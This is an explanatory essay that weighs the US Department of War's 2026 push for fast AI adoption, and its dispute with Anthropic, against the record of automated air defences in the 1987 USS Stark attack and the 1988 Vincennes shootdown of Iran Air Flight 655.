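# Rushed military automation and friendly fire as evidence about adopting AI at speed

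## The dispute over fast military adoption of AI, and how an automated weapon decides to fire

Armed forces have relied on automated weapons for decades. The best known are air-defence systems, such as the American Patriot missile battery and the Aegis combat system on US Navy warships. Their software detects aircraft and missiles on radar, identifies which are threats and can launch an interceptor with little or no human help. Crews using these systems have destroyed missiles that nobody could have stopped by hand, but they also shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and friendly jets in 2003. Shooting down the jets was friendly fire, or fratricide, which is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. The civilian airliner was misidentified, but shooting it down was not friendly fire. Militaries are now adding newer kinds of AI, including large language models, and the record of the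 older systems is some of the little combat evidence on how fast they should do so.

### The case for speed

The US Department of War (2026), a name the Department of Defense has also used since September 2025, set out its AI policy in a six-page memorandum dated 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. In it, the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senior leaders to build an "AI-first" fighting force because "speed wins" in military AI. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how far an AI system does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth does not define the word or estimate either risk, so he gives no argument for this priority.

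In the rest of the document, Hegseth describes a race in which commercial companies set the pace, with models improving so quickly that the department cannot keep working with ones that are "months or years old". He says the United States starts ahead because of its computing power, its capital markets and two decades of combat data, and must build on that lead. He also wants the department to put tools in operators' hands, gather their feedback within days and push out updates faster than the enemy can adapt, so that even failure "accelerates learning and improvement". *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), an outside analysis from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, reduces the strategy to the premise that the side that learns and fields fastest wins.

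The strongest argument for adopting AI quickly is that real users learn things in a week that a peacetime trial can miss. Learning through use works best where people notice failures quickly and can easily undo them. A bad summary from an office chatbot wastes ten minutes of someone's time, but an interceptor's strike on the wrong aircraft cannot be undone.

Hegseth also set out how the department would judge success. The Department of War began with seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One of them, GenAI.mil, gives three million civilian and military staff access to commercial models. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Project leaders report monthly on deployment velocity and operational cycle time. The Chief Digital and AI Office ranks a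 longer list of projects by speed and impact, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". Vendors must be able to get their newest models to the department's users within 30 days of public release. Errors could in principle count against a system's "mission impact", but the unclassified text includes no measure of error or reliability.

Formal testing comes up in a list of things to hurry. Hegseth orders the removal of "blockers" to data sharing, contracting, "test and evaluation and certification" and several other processes, and he creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive any requirement that does not come from statute. (The grammar allows a kinder reading, on which he wants to clear obstacles out of the testers' way. The end of the same sentence, about "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding",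 makes that reading hard to sustain.)

This policy can fairly be called speed-first adoption. It treats the rate at which a military fields AI as the main measure of success and accepts more technical risk to raise that rate. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said more bluntly that "speed defines victory in the AI era," as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

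### The case against unreliable weapons

The rival claim is that unreliable AI erodes the advantage it is meant to build. One prominent warning about reliability came from Anthropic, a supplier to the department, whose Claude language models US defence and intelligence agencies began using in 2024. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He said Anthropic would not knowingly supply "a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". He also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, mostly on civil liberties grounds.

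Amodei concedes that partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine are vital to the defence of democracy, and that fully autonomous ones may prove critical. Anthropic offered to work with the department on making them reliable, but he writes that the department has not accepted. He does not object to rapid adoption for intelligence analysis, operational planning or cyber operations, and he reports that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' use of Claude.

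In emails to the department, which Judge Rita Lin later quoted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Amodei said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Neither the public statement nor the quoted parts of the emails contain a test result or a failure rate. Anthropic also has a stake in the dispute, and Michael accused it of using the negotiations for publicity.

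Amodei's claim is also narrower than the claim that haste makes a military lose its advantage. A weapon can endanger its own side's troops and still leave that side stronger if it destroys enough enemy missiles. Showing that an unreliable weapon leaves its owner worse off requires comparing the losses its errors cause with the losses its owner would have suffered without it. Neither Amodei nor Hegseth attempts this comparison.

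### Where the dispute stands

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a contract clause permitting "all lawful uses". Hegseth then ordered, in his January memorandum, that similar language be added to all the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, said that other vendors had never raised them, and set a deadline of 27 February. On that day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a legal category Congress created to address the risk that an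 adversary might sabotage military systems.

The department also cited unreliability in its written justification. In a four-page memorandum, Michael warned that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", that Claude's behaviour could drift, and that a hostile vendor could disable it during an operation. Anthropic answered that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access it. The department did not rebut that evidence, and it conceded in court that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. That concession fits poorly with the January strategy, which calls for new models within a month of release. If every frontier model is a black box, the same doubt applies to whatever replaces Claude.

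Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had acted under two statutes. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic due process, and that the designation was arbitrary. She approved a permanent injunction but left the department free to choose another vendor. In the second case, before the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) challenges a notice the department issued under a separate procurement-security law. The model's unpredictability helped the department there. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas at the May hearing: "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable." On 25 September, Katsas wrote the opinion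 in a 2–1 decision for the department, holding that it was the secretary's job to balance the risks of new technology.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. Meanwhile, the department has been moving away from Anthropic voluntarily. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September on a fast-tracked migration to other companies' models.

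At the start of December 2026, each side has won one ruling. The judges ruled on retaliation, procedure and the limits of a secretary's authority, not on whether a language model is reliable enough to run a weapon, so evidence on reliability has to come from weapons that have fired.

### One engagement, step by step

Patriot and Aegis run mostly on rules that engineers wrote, whereas a language model learns its behaviour from training data, so accidents with these weapons do not predict in any detail how a language model will fail. But in both cases, a machine interprets sensor data under time pressure for people who cannot easily check its work.

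The radar of a missile battery guarding an airfield sends out pulses and picks up an echo from an object. The delay gives the object's distance, and the direction of the beam gives its bearing and height. This first step, detection, gives the software a single point in the sky. As more echoes arrive, the software joins the points into a track, its running record of one detected object, with the object's position, speed and assigned identity. Even at this stage, the software may split one aircraft into two tracks or confuse two aircraft whose paths cross. When several radars share data, the same object can also have different track numbers on different screens.

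The system or crew then classifies the track, which means deciding what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The software compares the track's speed, height and path with stored profiles. A fast, steep descent fits the profile of a missile, but if that profile is loose enough, a jet descending towards its runway also fits it.

The battery then tries identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply does not prove that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong codes, or the battery's own equipment may be faulty. Missiles carry no transponder, so if the software has already mislabelled a friendly jet as a missile, the crew expects no reply, and getting none seems to confirm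 the label.

The software then ranks the tracks by threat. Engagement authority, the permission to fire, may rest with the crew or with a higher commander, who can grant or withdraw it. People can also use evidence that the software may lack, such as flight schedules, agreed safe corridors, a voice on the radio or the knowledge that the enemy air force has not flown for a week. How much of this they can check depends on how much time they have. An object that the radar first detects 90 kilometres away, closing at 1.5 kilometres a second, arrives in 60 seconds, and the interceptor needs part of that minute for its own flight. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second takes six minutes to cover the same distance.

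The sequence ends with launch. A crew can sometimes destroy its own interceptor in flight, but it has only seconds to realise the mistake.

### Who has to act

An automated weapon can run identically in semi-automatic and automatic mode up to the decision to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the system makes a recommendation and fires only if a human authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a human stops it. An operator who freezes or is busy with another screen therefore prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but permits one in automatic mode. Militaries accept automatic mode because a salvo of missiles may leave no time for a person to approve each shot.

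Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems when the operator knows only what the machine displays. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. A long run of correct labels encourages it, as do time pressure and training that presents the label as a fact. An operator who approves every recommendation in effect turns semi-automatic mode into a slower automatic mode. Crews can also make the opposite error and dismiss a real warning after a night of false ones.

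### Misses and false alarms

Any system that must decide whether to fire will sometimes treat a harmless object as a threat (a false alarm) and sometimes treat a threat as harmless (a miss). Its designers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

Suppose the software gives every track a threat score and recommends firing on any track that scores above a threshold. Hostile objects tend to score high and harmless ones low, but the two groups overlap. In an invented example, the scores of harmless tracks follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of hostile tracks follow one centred on 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The battery sees 1,000 harmless objects and 10 hostile ones.

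| Setting | Hostile objects missed, out of 10 | Harmless objects marked for firing, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 2 | 1.6 | 23 |
| Threshold at 1.5 | 0.7 | 67 |
| Threshold at 1 | 0.2 | 159 |
| Threshold at 2, with a better sensor that moves hostile scores to 4 | 0.2 | 23 |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 catches between one and two more hostile objects but also marks 136 more harmless ones as hostile, because harmless objects are much more common. The better sensor achieves the same low miss rate with no extra false alarms. Better engineering can therefore reduce both misses and false alarms, while moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

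The right threshold depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that an object is hostile given all the evidence, *M* the harm from a miss and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Firing does less expected harm than holding when *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two harms are equal, the crew should fire only when the object is more likely hostile than not. If a miss is nine times as bad, a probability just over one in ten is enough. So a crew that fears a chemical warhead may reasonably fire on weak evidence, and a low threshold alone does not prove carelessness. A low threshold becomes a mistake if it stays in place after circumstances change. Once the enemy has stopped launching and many friendly aircraft are flying, *p* falls for every track on the screen.

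Hegseth's sentence about risk involves the same trade-off. He treats slow adoption as a serious miss and flawed adoption as a tolerable false alarm. Whether he is right depends on quantities he does not give.

### Premature fielding, and how to test a case for it

Premature fielding means putting a system into use, or into a new use, before the people responsible have understood how it can fail, fixed those failures or taught operators about them. Speed alone does not make fielding premature, since a team can field a simple tool within a month and know exactly how it breaks. A weapon with twenty years of service can still be fielded prematurely when its owner first uses it against a new kind of target. The usual way to discover how a system fails is operational testing, in which its real users try it under conditions meant to resemble combat.

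An accident with an automated weapon is not automatically evidence against speed-first adoption. A list of accidents also can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because militaries investigate friendly shootdowns at length but seldom publish their near misses. How much weight a case deserves depends on four questions.

1. Was a failure mode unknown or unfixed when the military fielded the system? Test reports and earlier incidents are the places to look. A fault that the engineers knew about and the crews did not also counts.

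2. Did the automation cause the harm? Sometimes software displays correct data and people misread it. The useful comparison is with the same crew, the same sensors and the same few minutes, minus the machine's label or recommendation.

3. What did the failure cost in military effectiveness? Deaths are grave whatever the answer, but advantage is a narrower matter. It covers lost aircraft and crews, batteries that commanders switch off afterwards and pilots who steer clear of their own side's defences, all set against the enemy missiles that the system stopped.

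4. Would delay have helped? It would have done so only if someone had used the time to find and fix the fault, and if going without the system in the meantime would have cost less than the accident did.

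## The missile attack on USS Stark in 1987

On the night of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 American sailors. Iran and Iraq were at war and both were attacking merchant ships. The United States, which was neutral but leaned towards Iraq, had warships patrolling the Gulf. Stark carried an automatic gun designed to destroy such missiles, but it never fired. Most well-known disasters with automated weapons involve false alarms, whereas here the gun failed to respond to a real attack. This makes Stark the strongest single case that people can also die because automation is held back.

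Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's formal investigation. The U.S. Navy (2018) released a version that includes his minute-by-minute findings but blacks out his opinions. The House Armed Services Committee's *Report on the staff investigation into the Iraqi attack* (1987) came from a quicker inquiry, which spent about three days in Bahrain. According to an analysis from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, the House staff interviewed only enlisted sailors while Sharp's team cross-examined everyone involved, so his findings deserve more weight where the accounts differ.

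### An hour of warning

Stark's crew learned of the aircraft at about 20:00, when it was roughly 200 nautical miles away. An American AWACS, a radar surveillance plane, was following it as track number 2202, and the destroyer USS Coontz relayed the track to Stark. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* (1987), the AWACS crew had labelled it "unidentified, assumed friendly, assumed Iraqi". Coontz, however, kept describing the same track by radio as an Iraqi aircraft flying a ship attack profile. Stark's crew could hear those calls in the combat information centre, the room from which they ran the ship's sensors and weapons. The captain, Glenn Brindel, had attended a briefing on similar Iraqi flights the day before. (Most accounts call the aircraft a Mirage F1, though MiGFlug's *Nobody Agrees What Attacked the Stark* notes that sources still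 disagree about the type.)

At 20:15, Brindel told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the officer in charge of the centre, to watch the track closely. At 20:50, the technician who operated the automatic gun went to the toilet without telling Moncrief. Five minutes later, Brindel asked from the bridge why the ship's own radar did not show the aircraft. An operator changed the range setting, and the jet appeared 70 miles out at 20:58. Brindel then went to his cabin, and nobody told him about the contact.

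At 21:03, when the jet was 43 miles away, a petty officer asked permission to radio a standard warning. Moncrief answered, "No, wait." He and his team expected the jet to fly past and had organised themselves to collect data for a routine report on the encounter.

At 21:05, the jet turned towards Stark at a distance of 32.5 miles, already within the 38-mile nominal range of its Exocet missiles. Nobody in the centre noticed the turn until 21:07, the same minute the pilot fired the first Exocet, which skims the sea and finds its target with its own radar. Moncrief sent for the captain, whom nobody could find, and told an ensign to take the unstaffed weapons control console. The ensign had to ask the ship's second-in-command, who was sitting there, to get up.

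The first radio warning went out at 21:08, as the second missile was leaving the jet. A lookout then shouted "missile inbound" over a telephone circuit, but the message never reached Moncrief. The first missile struck at about 21:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later.

Only the second missile exploded. The U.S. Navy investigators found that the first still did more damage because it carried burning propellant further into the ship. Crane (2019), in *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*, counts 21 wounded in addition to the 37 dead. A rough early estimate put the cost of repairs at $142 million.

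The Iraqi pilot misidentified the Stark. He fired in darkness using only his radar, and his superiors said he thought the ship was Iranian or supporting Iran.

### The state of each defence

Stark had several layers of defence, each with some automatic function. The table draws on the Navy findings, the U.S. Naval Institute analysis and *Ataque al USS "Stark"*, a tactical study by the Chilean naval officer Covacevich Castex.

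| Defence | State during the attack | What it could do automatically | Why the crew did not use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a radar-guided rapid-fire gun | In stand-by throughout | Find, track and shoot at an incoming missile | Its operator was absent, and Moncrief expected no attack |
| Chaff launchers, which throw up clouds of radar-reflecting decoys | Unarmed until about 21:08 | Launch decoys once armed | A sailor had to go on deck to arm them, and nobody then fired |
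| Warning receiver, which listens for hostile radars | On, with its audible alarm switched off | Match a signal to a stored list of threats and sound an alarm | The operator found that the alarm went off too easily |
| Two fire-control radars, which aim the ship's guns and missiles | One in stand-by, one only searching | Follow a target after an operator locked on | The crew locked on at 21:09, seconds before impact |
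| Automatic tracking for the air-search radar | Out of order | Start and update tracks without an operator | Nobody had repaired it, and the captain had not reported the fault |

In 1987, the Phalanx had three relevant settings. In stand-by, it had power but would not fire. In manual, a semi-automatic mode, its radar tracked targets and sounded alarms. The third setting was fully automatic.

Three days after the attack, Brindel told reporters that his crew normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. He said they were switching it to automatic when the first missile hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. But the Navy found that nobody had even switched the gun to manual. That may explain why it sounded no alarm. In the first weeks, officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System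 May Have Been Malfunctioning* thought the gun had been in manual and could not understand why it had not sounded one.

The gun also had maintenance problems, though they do not prove that it would have missed. It had been failing one of its tests intermittently because of a badly connected wire in its elevation circuitry. The crew had not fired it since 22 March and was overdue for a calibration firing, partly because some of them wrongly believed they could fire it only in approved gunnery areas.

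The warning receiver is harder to judge. It detected the jet's radar, but neither operator saw a missile warning. Covacevich Castex lists possible reasons: the receiver's library may have lacked the Exocet's signal, held outdated values for it or listed it as a friendly weapon. The Exocet was French, and according to the manufacturer only Soviet threats were permanently in the library. Navy Matters (2025), a naval blog, suggests instead that an operator briefly picked up the first missile's homing radar and that the officers misread it as a signal from the jet. On either account, because the alarm had been silenced, the crew lost a second chance to notice the threat.

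The operator's decision also gives some support to critics of unreliable automation. He turned off a working automatic alarm because of its false alarms, which he said distracted him from analysing other signals. The alarm therefore gave the ship no protection.

### Would more automation have saved the ship?

In the most favourable counterfactual, someone switches the Phalanx to automatic at 21:05, when the jet turned. The gun was designed to fire 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles within about a mile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. An Exocet flying at 600 miles an hour covers that mile in six seconds, enough time for the gun to fire about 300 rounds. A person who had to notice an alarm, interpret it and press a button could easily use up those six seconds. Automatic mode therefore had an advantage in this last layer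 of defence that better training could not fully match.

Even in automatic mode, the gun might have failed, because it could not fire in every direction. Covacevich Castex puts its blind arc at about 30 degrees on each side of the bow, and the missiles came in about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, at the edge of that arc. He thinks this is the most likely reason the gun detected nothing. Automatic mode would not have fixed this, but a 30-degree turn to starboard would have put the missiles 60 degrees off the bow, well clear of the blind arc. The crew had four minutes to make that turn after the jet turned, but Stark never manoeuvred between first radar contact and the second hit. According to Navy Matters, the more powerful fire-control radar was also blocked, so a turn could have cleared that too.

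The gun would also have needed to stop both missiles. The U.S. Naval Institute analysis attributes the casualties to the second missile. If so, even a late response could have saved nearly everyone. Sharp's evidence suggests otherwise, since the first missile did more damage even though it did not explode, and the investigators linked three deaths to its heat or flame. If the gun had an independent 70 per cent chance of stopping each missile, a figure invented for illustration, it would have stopped both about half the time.

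The two inquiries disagreed about whether the ship could have been sure of avoiding a hit. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that Sharp concluded the ship's combat system, "if properly employed", could have prevented even the first hit. The House staff, quoted in Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012), thought better action would have made a hit less likely but could not have ruled one out. On 14 May, three days before the attack, the Navy tested a cruiser and one of Stark's sister ships against simulated Exocets off Puerto Rico, and the results favour the House view. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy reportedly rated the defences only "adequate", and the ships sometimes lost track of the incoming missile.

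Brindel later put most of the blame on the equipment. In a letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, he wrote that the ship's radars and electronics "did not function as advertised". The Navy rejected this. If he was right, the case for more automation is weaker, because software that launched decoys whenever the receiver recognised a missile would have launched nothing if the receiver had failed to recognise it. The Phalanx had its own radar, so it did not depend on the receiver, but it still had a blind arc.

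A crew could also do much better with the equipment it had. On the same day as the Puerto Rico trial, an Iraqi Mirage approached Coontz in the Gulf. When it was 39 miles away, the ship's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The jet never turned towards the ship, so nobody knows whether these measures would have stopped an Exocet. But they show that the early steps Moncrief missed required an alert watch rather than a machine with permission to fire.

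Leaving an automatic gun armed among neutral traffic was also dangerous. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day. The U.S. Naval Institute counts 330 Iraqi anti-shipping missions in the previous nine months, which hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. The chance that any one flight would end in an attack on Stark therefore looked far below one in a hundred. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1987) defended Brindel on this ground, arguing that manual was the correct setting under rules meant to prevent diplomatic incidents. Neither inquiry's public findings include an estimate of how often an automatic Phalanx would have fired on something harmless, so nobody can say whether leaving it in automatic mode for a whole patrol would have saved more lives than it took.

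But Moncrief could have kept the gun on stand-by for most of the patrol and changed the setting as the jet approached. At 21:02, the jet's radar locked on to the ship for several seconds, and by 21:05 the jet was within range and heading almost straight for it. An attack had become much more likely, but the gun stayed on stand-by. Manual mode would have turned on the gun's own radar and alarm with no risk of an unauthorised shot. Automatic mode for the last few minutes would have added a modest risk to other aircraft, but it was the only setting that could respond quickly enough in the final mile.

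The Stark case therefore supports having automatic defences ready and switching them on when the evidence changes, but not leaving them on all the time or fielding them sooner. The Phalanx had been in service since 1980, but Stark lacked repairs, practice and a person in the operator's chair.

### Rules of engagement after the attack

The rules in force that night already gave Brindel the right and the duty to defend his ship against imminent attack, and they included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The staff who briefed him had described a deliberate attack as unlikely but an indiscriminate one as a significant danger.

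The culture around the rules of engagement encouraged restraint. According to the U.S. Naval Institute analysis, the regional command worried most before the attack about mines and political embarrassment, and shooting down a jet from Iraq, a near ally, would have been very embarrassing. Brindel told a reporter that an American warship had nearly shot down an Iranian 747 full of pilgrims after an AWACS passed on false information. He remembered this happening in 1985 and said superiors drilled the story into every captain in the Gulf. The Navy could not immediately confirm his account.

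President Reagan raised the alert level the day after the attack. The statement published by the Reagan Library (1987) warned that American forces would fire on Iranian or Iraqi aircraft flying in a pattern that showed hostile intent, unless their pilots gave adequate notice of their intentions. Commanders then received revised rules of engagement. A later U.S. Naval Institute article describes the revision as a clarification that commanders did not have to wait for the other side to shoot and had an unambiguous responsibility to protect their ships. In September 1987, the United States reissued its warnings to pilots and mariners in the Gulf. The following April, Reagan allowed captains to help neutral ships under attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorizes Defense of Neutral Ships in Gulf*.

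Officers' attitudes changed more than the written rules did. In April 1988, an admiral told Stars and Stripes (1988) that reluctance to shoot was a bigger problem than a trigger-happy commander, and that an enemy gets only "one free shot". After the 37 deaths on Stark, failing to fire at a real attacker seemed far worse than it had before, which lowered the threshold for firing.

Better training might have helped crews tell attackers from harmless traffic. American officers visiting Chile told their hosts that the Navy was studying how it trained tactical action officers, as Moncrief had been, and how its watch system exhausted crews. But the new readiness to shoot took effect at once. After USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, the Navy's investigators listed "the thought of the Stark incident" among the pressures on those involved.

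## The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iran Air Airbus over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The crew thought the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. Tapes from the ship's Aegis system, the Navy's most advanced air-defence system, show a climbing airliner with a civilian transponder code. The radar and computer data were correct and a person ordered the launch, so automation's role in the shooting is not obvious.

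The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the tapes with the crew's testimony (U.S. Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, 1988). The tapes contain the radar tracks, the transponder replies and many of the buttons that operators pressed, but not what the captain and his two main advisers called up on their own displays. The ship's internal voice circuits were not recorded either (Roberts, *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, 1992), so every explanation of the error relies partly on memory.

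### From take-off to launch

Vincennes was in a gun battle when the airliner took off. Iranian speedboats had fired at or near the ship's helicopter that morning, and Captain Will Rogers had headed for them at high speed, crossing into Iranian territorial waters. He opened fire at 10:13 local time. Four minutes later, Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The short scheduled flight to Dubai was leaving 27 minutes late, and its route took it almost straight towards the ship.

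The table gives distances from Vincennes in nautical miles.

| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, with civilian code 6760 | An operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders required for every aircraft from Iran |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sent its first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reported a military transponder code and a possible F-14 |
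| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Rogers's air-defence adviser told headquarters that an F-14 was approaching and that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, 360 knots | Rogers held his fire |
| 10:23 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet, 382 knots | An operator began reporting a descent, and Rogers decided to fire |
| 10:24:05 | About 12 miles, about 12,400 feet | Rogers turned the firing key |
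| 10:24:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile left the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

Rogers first heard of a possible threat only three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time on the speedboats. At 10:20, one of the ship's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, which threw books and loose equipment around the combat information centre. Rogers held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because his crew had detected no fighter radar, but he believed his missiles would become less effective once it was within 10 miles.

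The ship sent warnings on a military and a civilian distress frequency, but the airliner never answered. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the civilian frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

### How the airliner became an F-14

The Aegis computer did not misidentify the aircraft. Civilian and military aircraft can both reply to Mode III IFF signals, but the Airbus had no equipment for replying to the military Mode II. Aegis automatically sent IFF signals to every nearby track once a minute, and for this one it recorded only the Mode III code 6760. However, the identification supervisor was also sending signals from a separate control panel, where he saw a Mode II reply, 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

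The panel picked up replies from one area at a time, and that area did not move with the aircraft. According to Fogarty, the supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew away, the panel kept picking up replies from around the airport. A military aircraft on the ground there could have replied, and the weather that day carried signals unusually far. Nobody identified the aircraft that replied, but the console records support the rest of this account, and it is the best-documented way the equipment misled the crew. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the area follow the selected track.

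By 10:21, the large screen in front of the captain's team labelled the track as an F-14. The supervisor had looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account from the Navy's history office, attributes this to the flight's late departure, a time-zone difference and the dim light in the room. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard, but nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label.

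Crews in the Gulf also had little practice with airliners that looked threatening. In the month before the shootdown, American ships there challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Most were Iranian military aircraft, and only two were commercial flights.

### How USS Sides judged the same aircraft

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and tracked the same airliner with less advanced equipment. Two of its operators read a civilian code and concluded that the aircraft was a regular passenger flight, which Navy crews called a "Haj" flight. They remembered telling the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing it. Another witness described people in the room yelling about a commercial aircraft.

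Commander David Carlson, the captain of Sides, knew that Vincennes was calling the aircraft an F-14. He noted its altitude of 11,000 feet and judged that it was no threat to his ship because of its course, the lack of fighter radar, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and his past experience. As the U.S. Naval Institute describes his thinking, the track "had not behaved like a combat aircraft".

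According to Cox, Carlson decided the aircraft was an airliner but did not tell Vincennes because he assumed the Aegis ship had a better picture than he did. If so, he was right, and he deferred to a system whose data supported his conclusion. The regional commander had no usable live data of his own, and Fogarty lists confidence in Aegis among the commander's reasons for approving the engagement.

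Carlson had an easier decision than Rogers, because the airliner was not flying towards his ship, Sides, and his crew was not in a gun battle. But the comparison shows that people could identify the aircraft correctly, or at least see that it was behaving harmlessly, from the evidence available at the time.

### Why the crew reported a descent

The airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it, yet several people on Vincennes reported or later remembered a descent.

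Fogarty thought the cause was largely psychological. Drawing on advice from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, he suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced they know what is happening unconsciously distort new evidence to fit. The tactical information coordinator, an operator who passed ranges and altitudes to the captain's team, was sure that the aircraft was an F-14 and may have reported the dive he expected from an attacker. He said he used every gap on the voice circuit to remind the others about the aircraft, and he was reportedly yelling by the end. The officer advising Rogers passed on the reports as fact. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that a quick look at that officer's display would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

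The timing fits this explanation. The coordinator's reports were accurate until the airliner was about 15 miles away, shortly before the decision to fire. But a medical team's report, published in Rogers's memoir and quoted by Roberts, called it "highly implausible" that five or more people at separate displays would all misperceive the data in the same way. Rogers had an interest in a finding that cleared his crew. The argument also holds only if the crew members reached their conclusions independently, which Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted. Someone who hears a colleague shouting that an aircraft is diving may later remember seeing it dive. At least one crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

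Another explanation is that the coordinator misread a poor display. The large screens could not show live altitude. Operators could read it on a small text panel at their consoles, but they had to compare it with an earlier reading to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have confused range with altitude, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. The airliner climbed from about 11,000 feet to about 13,000 as it came from 15 miles away to 9, but the ranges "eleven, ten, nine", heard as thousands of feet, would have sounded like a dive.

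Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the mid-1970s at RCA, its main contractor, had warned about this part of the design, according to Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of how software procurement contributes to military accidents. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system, and he wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. "I wound up literally screaming at my boss," he recalled, but the finished system lacked the indicator. He also said that Navy officers would discuss the written software requirements with the engineers in one meeting of a few hours, which was too little time to design a display.

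The displays certainly had a design flaw. After seeing a mock-up of them, Crowe himself asked the Navy to consider showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. It is less certain that the flaw caused the false reports. Ding's account of the dispute at RCA relies on Jaffe's own memory, and confusing range with altitude does not explain why several people remembered figures of 7,700 or 7,800 feet.

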